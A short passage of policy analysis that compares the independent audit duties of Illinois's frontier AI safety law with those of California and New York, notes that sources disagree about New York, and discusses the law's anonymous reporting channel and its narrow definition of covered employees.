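Other US states require less auditing than Illinois, though sources disagree about New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, citing the Associated Press, reports that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. DLA Piper supports the first account, describing the Illinois law as the only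 one in the country that requires independent audits.

Employees may find a suspicious rule before an auditor does, as they did with Uber's Greyball. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a support engineer who finds an unexplained rule for one law firm might not qualify.
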